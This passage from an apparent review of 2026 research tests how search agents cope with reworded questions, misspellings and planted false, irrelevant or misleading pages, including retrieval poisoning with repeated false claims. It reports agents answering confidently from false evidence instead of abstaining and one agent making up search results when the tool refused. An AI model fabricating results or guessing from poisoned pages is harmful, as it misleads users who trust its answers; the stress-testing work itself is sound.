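Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, edited the user's question instead. They tested two systems that decide when to search. In Search-o1, the model writes search queries as it reasons, so Search-o1 is a search agent in the sense used here. DRAGIN triggers a search when the model's word probabilities suggest uncertainty.

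The researchers took 500 questions from each of six question sets and made six variants of each by machine. Twelve volunteers also wrote two rewrites each for 100 questions per set. An answer counted as right if it contained the reference answer, which is more lenient than requiring an exact match. The table gives the results for Search-o1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, using QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, and keyword search. Each figure is an average over three runs.

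| Version of the question | Sample of the change | Answers right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | "Who is the child of the director" | 62.2% |
| Less readable | "the progeny of the director" | 63.9% |
| Command | "Name the child of the director" | 63.7% |
| Statement | "I want to know who is the child" | 63.4% |
| Grammatical errors | "Who are the childs of the director" | 60.9% |
| Informal | "who's the kid of the director" | 59.4% |
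| Human rewrite | (varies) | 57.5% |
| Spelling errors | "childer", "directer" | 49.0% |

Most of the machine variants made little difference, and three scored slightly above the original. But spelling errors lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 50.6% in Jang and colleagues' main results, and the three-run averages show a similar drop of about 13 points. The standard deviation between runs was at most 2.3 points for any version, so ordinary variation can't explain the drop.

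The misspelling in this test may be too heavy to count as a small change in wording. In the sample, "Who is the child of the director of film Mukhyamantri (1996 Film)?" becomes "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme Mukhyamantri (1996 Film )?" A person could still work out the question, but five of the twelve words are wrong, and few typists would write "ght" for "the". The result is good evidence that heavy misspelling hurts a search agent, but weak evidence about the effect of a single typing error.

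When Jang and colleagues replaced keyword search with Contriever, an embedding search tool, spelling errors still reduced accuracy from 59.2% to 45.8%. Human rewrites scored 43.4% in the same set-up. The figures for human rewrites are much less precise than the others because each set has only 100 rewritten questions, and the original score they are compared with comes from the larger set.

Jang and colleagues also recorded whether the model chose to search. Human rewrites changed that decision in up to 55% of cases, depending on the question set. This figure appears to count questions where either or both of the two rewrites changed the decision, so a single rewrite would change it less often.

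To test whether randomness caused the flips, the researchers repeated the measurement on one question set at several temperatures. The decision flipped in 44.6% of cases at temperature zero and 42.7% at temperature one. If randomness in the model's output caused most of the flips, the rate should have been far lower at temperature zero. Asking each original question twice would have tested this more directly. A flipped decision also may not change the answer, because a model that knows the answer can be right without searching.

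Changes in the number of searches require the same caution. For QwQ-32B on 2WikiMultiHopQA, each variant changed the number of searches by about 80% on average compared with the original question. The change was 78% for statements, which didn't reduce accuracy, and 79% for spelling errors, which reduced it a lot. Since harmless and harmful edits had almost the same effect on the number of searches, much of the change is probably ordinary variation between runs.

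#### From different queries to wrong answers

Jang and colleagues also followed the effect through the run, which is a strength of the study. For the human rewrites, they compared each of the agent's queries with the one it had written at the same stage for the original question. The less similar the queries were, the more the retrieved documents differed, with a strong rank correlation of −0.75 between query similarity and document divergence. The link between dissimilar queries and missing the evidence was weaker (−0.35), and that between missing the evidence and losing accuracy was weaker still (−0.20).

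The researchers describe this as a causal chain. Correlations can't establish causation, but it makes sense that the links weaken, because different documents can contain the same fact and an agent that misses a page can search again. A test that measures only changes in the search results will therefore tend to exaggerate the harm to answers.

In one of their examples, the agent's first two queries were almost identical for the original question and the human rewrite, and found relevant evidence in both runs. The third queries differed somewhat, and by the fourth the agent was searching for a Korean film director in one run and a different person's year of birth in the other. A test that compared only the first queries would have missed this difference.

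#### Did the questions keep their meaning?

The same example shows that a rewrite can easily change the question. The original asks which of two films has the director who was born earlier. The rewrite starts "Who was born first director of", which asks for a person. An agent that correctly named the director would score 0 unless it also mentioned the film. The instructions let the volunteers lose or add information as long as the original answer still fitted, and this rewrite arguably breaks that condition.

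Two of the researchers read a random sample of 100 machine variants, and one passed 96 and the other 98. If 4% of all variants had changed meaning, and the agent lost every answer it would otherwise have got right on them, accuracy would fall by about 2.5 points. Bad edits at that rate could explain all of a two-point drop, but not a 13-point drop. The sample is also small, with only about 17 examples of each of the six kinds of edit.

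A better check is to give the edited question, without the original, to someone who has the relevant documents and ask for the answer. If the person gives a different answer from the original's, or can't tell what the question means, the tester should drop the edit. Embedding similarity is a poor substitute because it can miss a change in meaning. An embedding model will probably rate "Which director was born first?" and "Which director was born last?" as very similar because they share almost all their words, but they have opposite answers.

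### Which edits upset the search tool

Testing search tools without an agent can show how much of the trouble starts in the tools themselves. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) tested eight embedding search tools this way. Two of them, Contriever and BGE-M3, use an older, smaller type of language model. The other six use large language models like those behind chatbots, and three of the six have extra training for queries that require reasoning.

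The researchers applied five kinds of edit to queries from four datasets and measured how much ranking quality fell. The table gives the drops on MS MARCO, a set of short web queries. The sample edits come from one of the other datasets.

| Edit | Sample | Relative drop on MS MARCO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace a word with a synonym | "come out" to "arriving out" | 22–27% |
| Paraphrase the query | "why does king from tekken wear a mask" to "Why the King of Tekken Wears a Mask" | 13–20% |
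| Remove common words | "where does the donkey talk in the bible" to "donkey talk bible" | 3–10% |
| Misspell one word | "party" to "paryt" | 6–12% for the three general-purpose large models, about 42% for Contriever |

Large language models helped with misspellings, but not reliably. Two of the tools with extra training for reasoning lost about 27%, compared with 17% for BGE-M3. With synonyms, all the tools lost similar amounts. Replacing an old embedding tool with a new one may therefore help a search agent handle misspellings but leave it just as vulnerable to changes in vocabulary.

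Some of the 22–27% in the synonym result may come from broken phrases rather than from the synonyms themselves. An automatic method that picks the nearest word in a list will produce many queries like "When did the apple iphone se arriving out", which is not English. The fifth edit, which swaps two random words, has the same problem but worse. It turned "who plays the doc in back to the future" into "who back the doc in plays to the future", which breaks up the film's title.

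Query length may explain part of the difference between datasets. Paraphrasing reduced performance by 13–20% on MS MARCO, where queries average six words, but by only about 3% on HotpotQA, where questions average more than 17. Li and colleagues suggest that a long query has enough redundancy to make up for a lost word, while a short one doesn't. This explanation is plausible but not demonstrated, because the datasets also differ in other ways, such as subject matter.

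These percentages don't translate directly into lost answers. Li and colleagues used a standard ranking score, nDCG@10, which gives more credit to relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. When only one document is relevant and it sits at rank *r*, the score is

1 / log₂(*r* + 1)

If the document slips from first to second place, the score falls 37%, from 1 to 0.63, but an agent that reads the top three results still sees it. If it slips from third to fourth, the score falls only 14%, from 0.50 to 0.43, but the agent no longer sees it. A more useful measure for search agents is how often the edit pushes every page containing the answer out of the results the model reads.

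#### A test in which typing errors hardly mattered

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAFT*, found that typing errors had almost no effect. RAFT is a system from Microsoft that finds past technical support cases similar to a current one. The researchers compared it with ordinary retrieval, using the record of the current case as the query. For each query, they made a copy with typing errors by swapping neighbouring letters in 2% of the words with five or more letters, and gave the same copy to both systems. They checked whether the top five cases still included one with the same underlying problem.

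The share of successful searches changed by between −0.22 and +0.33 percentage points, which is practically nothing. The paired design is sound and makes small differences easier to detect, but the edit was tiny relative to the query. Each query contained the first 30% or 60% of the messages in a case, and a full case averages about 2,800 tokens. Only a handful of the hundreds of words in a query contained errors, whereas in the test by Li and colleagues, one error could affect a sixth of the query.

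The same systems were vulnerable to other edits. When Zhang and colleagues inserted one message from an unrelated kind of case, RAFT's success rate fell by 9 to 11 points and ordinary retrieval's fell by 26 to 49. Unlike a few misplaced letters, which barely change a long description, a whole message on another subject pulls the search towards the wrong cases.

So the two findings on typing errors don't conflict. An edit does more harm when it damages more of the identifying information, and testers should report the query length and the number of changed words along with the score. Neither study measured final answers in these tests, so they don't show whether an agent would have noticed the problem and searched again.

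### Edits that an agent might make itself

A test of the agent's own queries should use wording changes that could plausibly occur in them. In the runs Pezzuti and colleagues recorded, these queries were short. With keyword search, the larger Search-R1 model and AutoRefine both averaged about six words per query on MS MARCO and eight or nine on HotpotQA, so changing one word alters roughly a ninth to a sixth of the query.

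Li and colleagues found that paraphrasing HotpotQA's long questions did little harm. An agent's queries are much shorter, so paraphrasing them may do more harm. The result for short MS MARCO queries is probably a better guide to an agent's behaviour than tests on the original questions.

An agent's rewriting can also help the search. In another experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an agent read the support case and wrote its own search queries for RAFT. When it had only the customer's first message, it found a matching case 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.2% when the message itself was the query. The agent could also restrict the search to one category of case, so better wording may account for only part of the gain.

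Typing errors are realistic in a user's question but less so in an agent's query, since language models seldom misspell ordinary words, although a model may copy a misspelled name from the question. Synonyms and missing or extra keywords are more plausible than typing errors in an agent's query, because the randomness in how a model chooses words can produce them. Randomly swapping two words inside a title is hard to justify for either questions or queries.

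The agent itself is the best source of realistic edits. A tester can run it twice on the same questions and pair the first queries from each run. The agent writes its first query before seeing any results, so both queries in a pair come from the same context and differ only through ordinary variation. Sending both to the search tool shows how much these changes in wording affect the results. A tester can also pair queries from different agents using the dataset from Pezzuti and colleagues, which stores every query unaltered, with its question and its place in the run, for three agents that answered the same questions. Two agents may differ more in wording than one agent does between runs, which would make these pairs a somewhat harsher test.

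Deleting a random word is easy to program, and it is one of the edits that Fu and colleagues used both here and in their later test of complete runs. The trouble is that it often changes what the text asks for. Take the query *Alan Turing doctorate university*:

| Deleted word | Remaining query | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Alan* | *Turing doctorate university* | Still asks for the same thing |
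| *university* | *Alan Turing doctorate* | Still likely to find the right page |
| *doctorate* | *Alan Turing university* | Fits Cambridge and Manchester as well as Princeton |
| *Turing* | *Alan doctorate university* | No longer identifies anyone |

Two of the four deletions leave the request intact, but the other two remove essential information. An average over all four would mix sensitivity to wording with the effect of losing that information, and it would depend on how many essential words the queries happened to contain.

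If the deletion is in the agent's query, the tester can still use all four cases. The full user question remains in the model's context, so the agent can notice that the results are about the wrong university and search again. The tester should label the last two cases as damaged queries and report them separately from the first two. If the deletion is in the user question, the agent has no other copy to compare it with. When "the university where Alan Turing took his doctorate" becomes "the university where Alan Turing took his", the agent is right to ask what is missing, even though exact match would give it 0.

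## Testing irrelevant, untrustworthy and false evidence

A well-worded query can still return a bad page. Testing how an agent handles bad pages is harder than testing a change in wording, because the agent writes its own queries and testers can't know in advance which queries their pages must match. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) solved this by replacing the search tool with a language model that writes a new page for every query.

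### A search tool that writes its own pages

Each time the agent searches, the simulator draws three yes-or-no labels, for trustworthiness, relevance and factuality. The tester sets the probability of each separately. If factuality is set to 50%, each page is equally likely to be true or false, whatever its other two labels. The simulator then prompts Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, to write one page of about 100 words that fits the labels, and returns it with a title and a web address.

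Rousseau and colleagues give sample pages for the query "Debussy innovations orchestral color impressionism":

| Type of page | How the simulator makes it | Sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrustworthy | Takes an address from a list of fake and misleading websites and asks for clickbait, but keeps the facts true | An excited post about a "French rebel" who threw out the boring old rules |
| Irrelevant | Writes a true page for an unrelated question | The siege of Sparta in 272 BC |
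| False | Asks for severe factual errors | Debussy as a 17th-century composer who wrote only for the harpsichord |

True pages draw on the evidence that comes with each question set, which keeps the generator from getting dates and places wrong by accident.

Three people checked whether 50 pages matched their labels, with at least two people reading each page. They agreed with the intended label 96.4% of the time for trustworthiness and 85.5% for factuality. On factuality, 13 of 69 judgements found something false in pages meant to be true, while only 1 of 31 disagreed with the label on pages meant to be false. So the "all true" condition probably contains some errors, which would make false pages look slightly less harmful than they are. Nobody checked relevance, because the simulator guarantees that a page is irrelevant by switching to a different question.

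The experiment tested 12 systems on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus. Each system attempted every question in seven scenarios, for a total of 33,600 runs, each limited to 100 searches. In one scenario, every page was good. In the other six, one of the three properties was set to 50% or 0% while the other two stayed at 100%.

Six of the systems were GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, two small OpenAI models from 2025, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The others were Search-R1, AutoRefine, ASearcher, SpiqaDR (which the researchers trained on scientific papers), and DR Tulu with and without its written reasoning.

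Each system ran each question only once per scenario, so the study has no baseline flip rate. Each figure is based on 400 questions, which gives confidence intervals of at most about five percentage points either way. A change of 20 points is therefore safe to interpret, unlike a change of two or three.

### Five ways a run can end

Exact match would put every run that isn't correct into one category. Rousseau and colleagues use five outcomes:

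- The final answer is correct.
- The final answer is wrong but confident.
- The agent abstains, meaning it says it doesn't know or lacks enough information.
- The agent uses up its 100 searches without answering.
- The run stops without a properly marked answer, often because of a formatting error.

Software detects the last two, and a language model, GPT-4.1, sorts the remaining answers into the first three. The table gives the shares of runs that gave correct and wrong answers, with both question sets combined. The remaining runs ended without an answer.

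| System | All pages good | All untrustworthy | All irrelevant | All false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search-R1 | 80.2 / 19.5 | 79.0 / 21.0 | 14.5 / 79.2 | 10.5 / 89.5 |
| SpiqaDR | 61.0 / 30.5 | 63.7 / 29.8 | 4.5 / 52.2 | 4.8 / 79.8 |
| AutoRefine | 67.4 / 14.4 | 70.2 / 16.0 | 7.1 / 31.1 | 6.5 / 65.0 |
| DR Tulu | 59.8 / 28.4 | 40.9 / 20.5 | 11.6 / 33.8 | 11.1 / 59.1 |
| DR Tulu, no reasoning | 55.1 / 20.6 | 41.9 / 21.6 | 11.8 / 73.9 | 7.3 / 66.9 |
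| GPT-5-mini (low) | 71.0 / 15.0 | 62.0 / 15.5 | 31.2 / 24.8 | 29.0 / 26.0 |
| GPT-5-mini (medium) | 81.0 / 12.0 | 68.0 / 11.5 | 31.2 / 23.2 | 30.5 / 32.8 |
| GPT-5-mini (high) | 63.2 / 3.8 | 33.0 / 4.0 | 24.0 / 5.2 | 24.2 / 8.2 |

#### Untrustworthy pages

When every page came from a junk site, Search-R1's accuracy went from 80.2% to 79.0%, which is within the margin of error, and it never abstained. The facts on these pages were still true, so an agent could ignore sources without losing accuracy, and the result doesn't establish that Search-R1 is robust. DeepStress changes one property at a time and never produces a page that is both disreputable and false, which is the case where distrust would help.

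The GPT-5 models did respond to the junk sites. At low effort, GPT-5-mini abstained more often (22.5% of runs, up from 14.0%). At high effort, it used up all 100 searches more often (62.7% of runs, up from 32.0%). The GPT-5 models and DR Tulu also named a particular website or type of source in their queries more often, apparently to find better sources.

Whether an agent should refuse to answer from a true but disreputable page is a matter of judgement. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy for language models, requires a model to abstain when its only source is plainly untrustworthy. A user might prefer an answer with a warning about the source, but none of the five outcomes covers that.

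#### Irrelevant pages

Irrelevant pages did far more damage. Search-R1's wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 79.2%, even though the pages didn't answer the questions. For example, one page shown for a question about Debussy was about the siege of Sparta. The simulator returns one page per search, so an agent in this condition never sees useful evidence and should say that it found none.

Search-R1's training probably explains why it didn't abstain. It was rewarded only for answers that exactly matched the reference, so "I don't know" scored the same as a wrong answer and guessing could only help. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with the same recipe and tested it on questions whose evidence they had deleted. Abstention fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 training steps. This is better evidence of training's effect than the comparison between Search-R1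 and the GPT-5 models, which also differ in size and many other ways.

Agents can also recognise that pages are irrelevant and still answer wrongly. Rousseau and colleagues used a language model to check samples of the agents' reasoning for complaints about the evidence. When every page was irrelevant, SpiqaDR pointed this out in nearly 80% of the sampled steps on BrowseComp-Plus and nearly all of them on HotpotQA. It abstained more often than before, but still gave a wrong answer in 52.2% of runs. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) similarly reports that other tool-using agents rarely stopped relying on a source after judging it useless.

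#### Why relevant but false pages are harder to reject

Of the 12 systems, all except DR Tulu without reasoning gave more wrong answers when every page was false than when every page was irrelevant.

An agent can spot an irrelevant page by comparing it with the query. A false page on the right subject passes that comparison, so the agent needs other information to reject it, such as its own knowledge or a second page that disagrees. The false page also gives the agent an answer to copy, whereas an irrelevant page leaves it to guess or abstain. For example, SpiqaDR abstained in 38.0% of runs with irrelevant pages but only 15.2% of runs with false ones.

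Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, predicted this pattern for systems that retrieve once and then answer, reasoning that a model can fall back on memory when a page merely lacks information. They tested five models on multiple-choice exam questions, and false content did substantially more harm than uninformative content. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 98.6% with accurate pages, but it did worse with false pages (27%) than with no pages (42.3%).

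DeepStress's irrelevant pages are also easy to recognise because they cover an entirely different subject. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) cites earlier work in which random passages did not reduce answer quality, but irrelevant passages that resembled the question did. DeepStress doesn't test true text that answers a closely related question, a case between its irrelevant and false pages.

#### AutoRefine and DR Tulu

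AutoRefine summarises and filters the evidence after each search, which is meant to help it cope with irrelevant material, but this step didn't make it cautious. With irrelevant pages, it never abstained, and about 81% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 18% when the pages were good. As a share of all runs, wrong answers rose only from 14.4% to 31.1%, which looks much better than Search-R1's result, but the share of runs with no marked answer also rose, from 18.2% to 61.9%.

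The two versions of DR Tulu use the same trained model, but in the no-reasoning version, the surrounding software closes each block of reasoning as soon as the model opens it. With irrelevant pages, both versions were correct about equally often (11.6% of runs for the normal version and 11.8% for the no-reasoning version). The normal version gave fewer wrong answers (33.8% against 73.9%), but more of its runs ended without a marked answer (36.1% against 3.3%). Written reasoning therefore seems to prevent many wrong answers without making correct ones more common.

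Rousseau and colleagues suggest that reasoning may prevent some wrong answers but cause more formatting failures. But many of the unfinished runs might have given wrong answers if they had finished properly. Of the answers given, 74% were wrong with reasoning and 86% without, a much smaller gap than in the raw figures. Reporting only wrong answers makes an agent that crashes look better, because its unfinished runs aren't counted as wrong.

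### A score that gives credit for not answering

Five outcomes describe an agent well but don't rank one agent against another. For that, Rousseau and colleagues propose the reliability-aware score (RAS). It starts from the reliability of the evidence, ρ, which is the product of the shares of pages that were trustworthy (*T*), relevant (*R*) and factual (*F*):

ρ = *T* × *R* × *F*

Each run then receives a score:

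| Outcome | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Correct | 1 |
| Abstention or search budget used up | 1 − ρ |
| Wrong, or no marked answer | 0 |

Suppose half the pages are false but their other properties are good, so ρ = 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. One agent answers 100 questions and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. A second gets 40 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on the other 50.

First agent: (50 × 1 + 50 × 0) / 100 = 0.50

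Second agent: (40 × 1 + 10 × 0 + 50 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.65

Accuracy alone would favour the first agent. The score favours the second, which gave ten fewer right answers but 40 fewer wrong ones.

Under this formula, abstaining scores 1 − ρ, so answering improves an agent's expected score only if its chance of being right is greater than that. The threshold is 50% when half the evidence is reliable. It drops to 10% when 90% is reliable, so an agent can gain by answering even when it is probably wrong. When none of the evidence is reliable, an agent that always abstains gets a perfect score.

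The reward that Yang, Zeng and Li used to train their agent sets the price of a wrong answer directly. In simplified form, a correct answer to an answerable question earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering beats abstaining when

*p* − λ(1 − *p*) > 0, which means *p* > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the threshold is 50% regardless of how good the evidence is, and the two agents above would score 0 and 0.30. A tester who cares about the harm errors do may find this easier to defend, because λ makes the penalty for errors explicit. The reliability-aware score has the advantage that agents are expected to answer more often when the evidence is better.

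#### Abstaining and running out of searches

Scoring an exhausted search budget the same as an abstention has a large effect on the ranking. When every page was untrustworthy but contained true information, GPT-5-mini at high effort answered 33.0% of questions correctly, abstained on 0.2% and ran out of searches on 62.7%. Since ρ is zero in this condition, all three outcomes count in full, giving a score of 0.96. This places it above Search-R1, which answered 79.0% correctly and scores 0.79.

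Rousseau and colleagues acknowledge that running out of searches isn't equivalent to abstaining, and that they grouped the two to simplify comparison between agents with different search budgets. They mention giving less credit for running out of searches as an alternative. If it earned half as much as abstaining, GPT-5-mini's score would fall to 0.65, below Search-R1's.

There is a strong case for giving an exhausted budget less credit than an explicit "I don't know", because the user learns nothing from it after 100 searches. Running out also isn't necessarily a response to bad evidence, since GPT-5-mini at high effort did so in 32.0% of runs when every page was good. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should decline to act, is stricter and counts only an explicit refusal or a request for clarification. Testers should report the two outcomes separately and check whether their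 ranking changes when the credit does.

Some of the published scores also don't match the published outcomes. Averaged over the three conditions in which one property was at 0%, GPT-5-nano at low effort gave a wrong answer in 35% of runs. Its score therefore can't exceed 0.65, but the results table lists 0.83. The researchers cite GPT-5-nano at medium effort as an example of a score that stayed steady as the evidence got worse, at 0.83 with good pages and 0.84 with bad ones. Calculated from the outcome rates, the second figure would be about 0.73. Search-R1's score of 0.37 does match its outcomes, so the broad contrast between it and the GPT-5 models still holds.

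### Searching when there is nothing to find

Running out of searches is an extreme form of over-searching, which Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) define in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* as continuing to search when it no longer improves the result. They built a set of 1,188 questions, half of which have no answer because they ask about the future, rest on a false premise (such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?"), or leave out necessary information.

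Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstentions on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. When the researchers let o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, search more times per question, its accuracy levelled off after about seven searches while its abstentions kept falling.

The content of search results seems to strongly affect whether models abstain. On unanswerable questions, models abstained about 90% of the time or more when the retrieved pages only indicated that there was no answer, but less than 20% of the time when the pages only seemed to support one. Xie and colleagues grouped the questions by what the search happened to return, so part of this gap may reflect how obviously unanswerable each question was. Few pages say that something is unknown, and such pages made up only 13% to 22% of what the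 models retrieved for these questions. This scarcity may lead an agent to treat missing evidence as a reason to search again.

To measure the waste, Xie and colleagues divide the total cost of all runs by the number of correct responses, including correct abstentions. The cost of a run is

generated tokens + 0.25 × input tokens + 500 × number of searches

The weights reflect typical prices for language models and search services, so a tester with a free local search tool should change them. When the researchers replaced an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web text, the average cost per correct response rose 3.6-fold. Accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the increase in cost.

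DeepStress uses the same cost formula and found a similar increase. The average cost of a run almost doubled when one property went from 100% to 0%. GPT-5-nano at medium effort cost 3.5 times as much, while AutoRefine's cost didn't change because it rarely searched more.

Instructing models to assess whether a question is answerable before answering it helps somewhat. When Xie and colleagues tested this with six models, correct abstentions on unanswerable questions rose from 50.2% to 61.5%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. The gain outweighs the loss for most uses, but the models still tried to answer more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

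### When a right answer comes from memory

When every page was false, GPT-5-mini at medium effort still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. It can't have found those answers in the evidence, so Rousseau and colleagues ran a no-search control in which each system saw only the question. GPT-5-mini answered 65.5% correctly in that control.

The control makes the first result harder to interpret. GPT-5-mini may have identified and rejected the false pages, or it may have answered from its training data and largely ignored them. The score would be about the same either way. HotpotQA's questions come from Wikipedia and have circulated for years, so both the facts and the questions are probably in recent models' training data.

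Comparing the two conditions shows whether false pages overrode what a system already knew:

| System | HotpotQA, no search | HotpotQA, every page false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini (medium) | 65.5% | 60% |
| Search-R1 | 32.0% | about 21% |
| AutoRefine | 25.0% | about 13% |
| SpiqaDR | 21.0% | about 10% |
| DR Tulu | 18.5% | about 22% |

The approximate figures are double each system's combined score on the two question sets, because almost no answers on BrowseComp-Plus were correct in this condition. Search-R1, AutoRefine and SpiqaDR did clearly worse with false pages than with none, so the pages kept them from giving correct answers they could otherwise have given. For GPT-5-mini and DR Tulu, the difference is too small to interpret with 200 questions and one run of each.

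Lucky guesses also inflate the control's score. Some HotpotQA questions ask for a comparison, often between two named things, so a guess has a good chance of being right. Without search, Search-R1 answered 72.7% of these comparison questions correctly, but only 20.5% of the questions that require following a link from one fact to another.

BrowseComp-Plus avoids most of this. No system answered more than 2% of its questions without search, so a correct answer almost always comes from the evidence. It is particularly useful at 50% factuality. The true pages all draw on the same evidence, while the false ones weren't written to agree with each other, so an agent that searches several times can look for the claim that keeps appearing.

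Rousseau and colleagues conclude that nobody should evaluate search agents on HotpotQA without a no-search control. A tester can also keep only the questions the agent fails without search, running the control several times to allow for ordinary variation.

The problem is likely to grow as models learn more. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested what agents do when the search tool refuses to return results. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models mostly declined to answer, while Search-R1 made up search results. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory.

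### Beyond one synthetic page at a time

DeepStress gives the tester control but makes the test less realistic. Its junk pages are heavily exaggerated, and anyone who knows the subject can spot some of its factual errors at once, so real misinformation may be harder to reject. The good condition is also too easy, because every search returns a relevant page based on the right evidence, whereas real search tools often miss the pages that BrowseComp-Plus questions require. Search-R1's 80.2% is therefore a baseline for comparison but a poor guide to its accuracy in ordinary use.

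The largest simplification is that each search returns one page, so an agent never sees a true page beside a false one and must search again to compare sources.

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept existing benchmarks but corrupted what the tools returned, including with errors, misleading content, missing data, irrelevant padding and tool failures. A language model wrote the corruptions, following instructions that the researchers had tuned to harm a strong agent as much as possible while leaving each task solvable. A better agent could therefore have succeeded, whereas in DeepStress at 0% factuality the evidence contains no right answer.

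Wang and colleagues tested 24 models, running each task four times. They report that scores on the search tasks, drawn from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, fell by an average of 16.8%. The scores in their results table give a slightly larger relative loss of about 20%, from about 36% correct to 29%. Models in reasoning mode lost about 22% and the others about 18%, so extended reasoning gave no protection. The researchers found that reasoning models often treated the noise as meaningful and built an argument around it.

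The search figure combines false content with tool failures, which did the most damage across the benchmark as a whole. It doesn't measure how much of the loss came from agents believing something untrue. Testers would need to report each type of corruption separately to find that out.

Yang, Zeng and Li used a setup closer to an ordinary search. Their agents queried a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages and read the top three results each time. The researchers left the passage with the right answer in place and added one or more paraphrased copies of a false claim. They counted a failure only when an agent that had been right switched to that particular false answer. Ordinary variation between runs would rarely produce that switch, so the measure depends much less on the baseline flip rate than a count of all lost correct answers does.

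A single false copy overturned 29% to 48% of correct answers from Search-R1 and three sizes of Qwen2.5, and eight copies overturned 58% to 66%. Search-R1 had the highest rate at every number of copies. The copies worked mainly by keeping agents from finding the true passage, because they filled the top results and the agents stopped searching once they had read an answer. Three agents built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model found the true passage in 53% to 72% of runs with one copy, but in only 20% to 31% with eight.

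When those agents did find the true passage, they accepted the false claim in 25% to 34% of cases with eight copies, no more often than with one. When they didn't find it, they accepted the claim in 70% to 85% of cases. Some of that gap may arise because agents find the true passage more easily on easier questions, but it still points to a weakness that DeepStress can't detect. An agent might weigh conflicting pages well and still fail because it stops searching before it finds the true passage. Filtering the pages it has read wouldn't help, since the true passage isn't among them.

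Larger models have the same weakness. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) gave six frontier models unlimited access to truthful pages but placed one plausible false article at the top of their search results. Their accuracy collapsed, and they ran barely more searches than they did without the article.

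## Testing true evidence for the wrong question and pages written to mislead

A page can be accurate and on the right subject and still lead an agent to a wrong answer. Suppose a user asks which film won the Oscar for Best Picture in 2017. A page may accurately report that the presenters first announced *La La Land*, but the winner was *Moonlight*. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) open *Lazy Grounding* with a Best Picture mix-up of this kind. They use "lazy grounding" to mean that an agent answers the user's question with the true answer to a closely related one.

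They call such text "nearby evidence". It would pass both a fact-checker and a filter for unreliable websites. To reject it, the agent has to compare the page with the exact terms of the question.

### Building a test from neighbouring questions

1. Take a benchmark question with a known answer, such as how many studio albums Mercedes Sosa published from 2000 to 2009 (three).
2. Have a language model change one condition so that the answer changes. From 2001 to 2009, the answer is two.
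3. Have a separate check confirm that the evidence supports the new answer, that the old answer no longer fits, and that the new question has only one answer.
4. Write search results and pages that truthfully answer the new question.
5. Add them to what the search tool can return, and ask the agent the original question.

Some rewritten questions changed a date. Others asked for a person's brother instead of the person, or for an empress's sons instead of all her children. For each question, Zhang and colleagues wrote ten results that all gave the same neighbouring answer but worded the question differently.

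They didn't publish any of these pages. For the benchmarks that use the live web, their software took ten real Google results, added the ten planted pages, ranked all twenty by embedding similarity to the agent's query, and returned the top ten.

Three people checked a sample of 40 rewrites. They found that the new answer was wrong for the original question in all 40, but could confirm that it was correct for the new question in only 34. Some of the supposedly true pages may therefore be false, which slightly weakens the claim that true evidence alone caused the errors.

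### Results on four benchmarks

The experiment tested Tongyi DeepResearch (an open model from Alibaba built for research tasks), GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all running in the same surrounding software. It used 100 questions each from GAIA, BrowseComp-Plus, the search part of xbench, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions). Each model answered every question three times with the planted pages and three times without them.

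The adoption rate is the share of runs with planted pages in which the agent's final answer was the neighbouring answer. The last column splits this rate by whether the agent was right in the clean run.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, clean to planted | Adoption | Adoption if clean run right / wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | xbench | 69.3% to 52.0% | 27.0% | 20.7% / 41.3% |
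| | GAIA | 66.0% to 57.3% | 17.7% | 14.1% / 24.5% |
| | BrowseComp-Plus | 27.0% to 19.3% | 36.3% | 28.4% / 39.3% |
| | HLE | 28.7% to 26.7% | 17.7% | 25.6% / 14.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | xbench | 65.0% to 52.7% | 23.0% | 19.0% / 30.5% |
| | GAIA | 59.0% to 53.3% | 22.0% | 14.7% / 32.5% |
| | BrowseComp-Plus | 31.7% to 22.0% | 29.0% | 33.7% / 26.8% |
| | HLE | 30.7% to 24.3% | 15.0% | 13.0% / 15.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | xbench | 74.3% to 71.0% | 7.7% | 6.7% / 10.4% |
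| | GAIA | 62.3% to 57.0% | 10.7% | 9.6% / 12.4% |
| | BrowseComp-Plus | 43.0% to 52.3% | 5.0% | 6.2% / 4.1% |
| | HLE | 46.7% to 44.7% | 13.7% | 10.0% / 16.9% |

Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average, and the largest drop was 17.3 points, for Tongyi on xbench. Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 rows, and in six of those the 95% confidence interval for the drop excludes zero. Adoption occurred in every row and averaged about 19%, roughly three times the average drop in accuracy.

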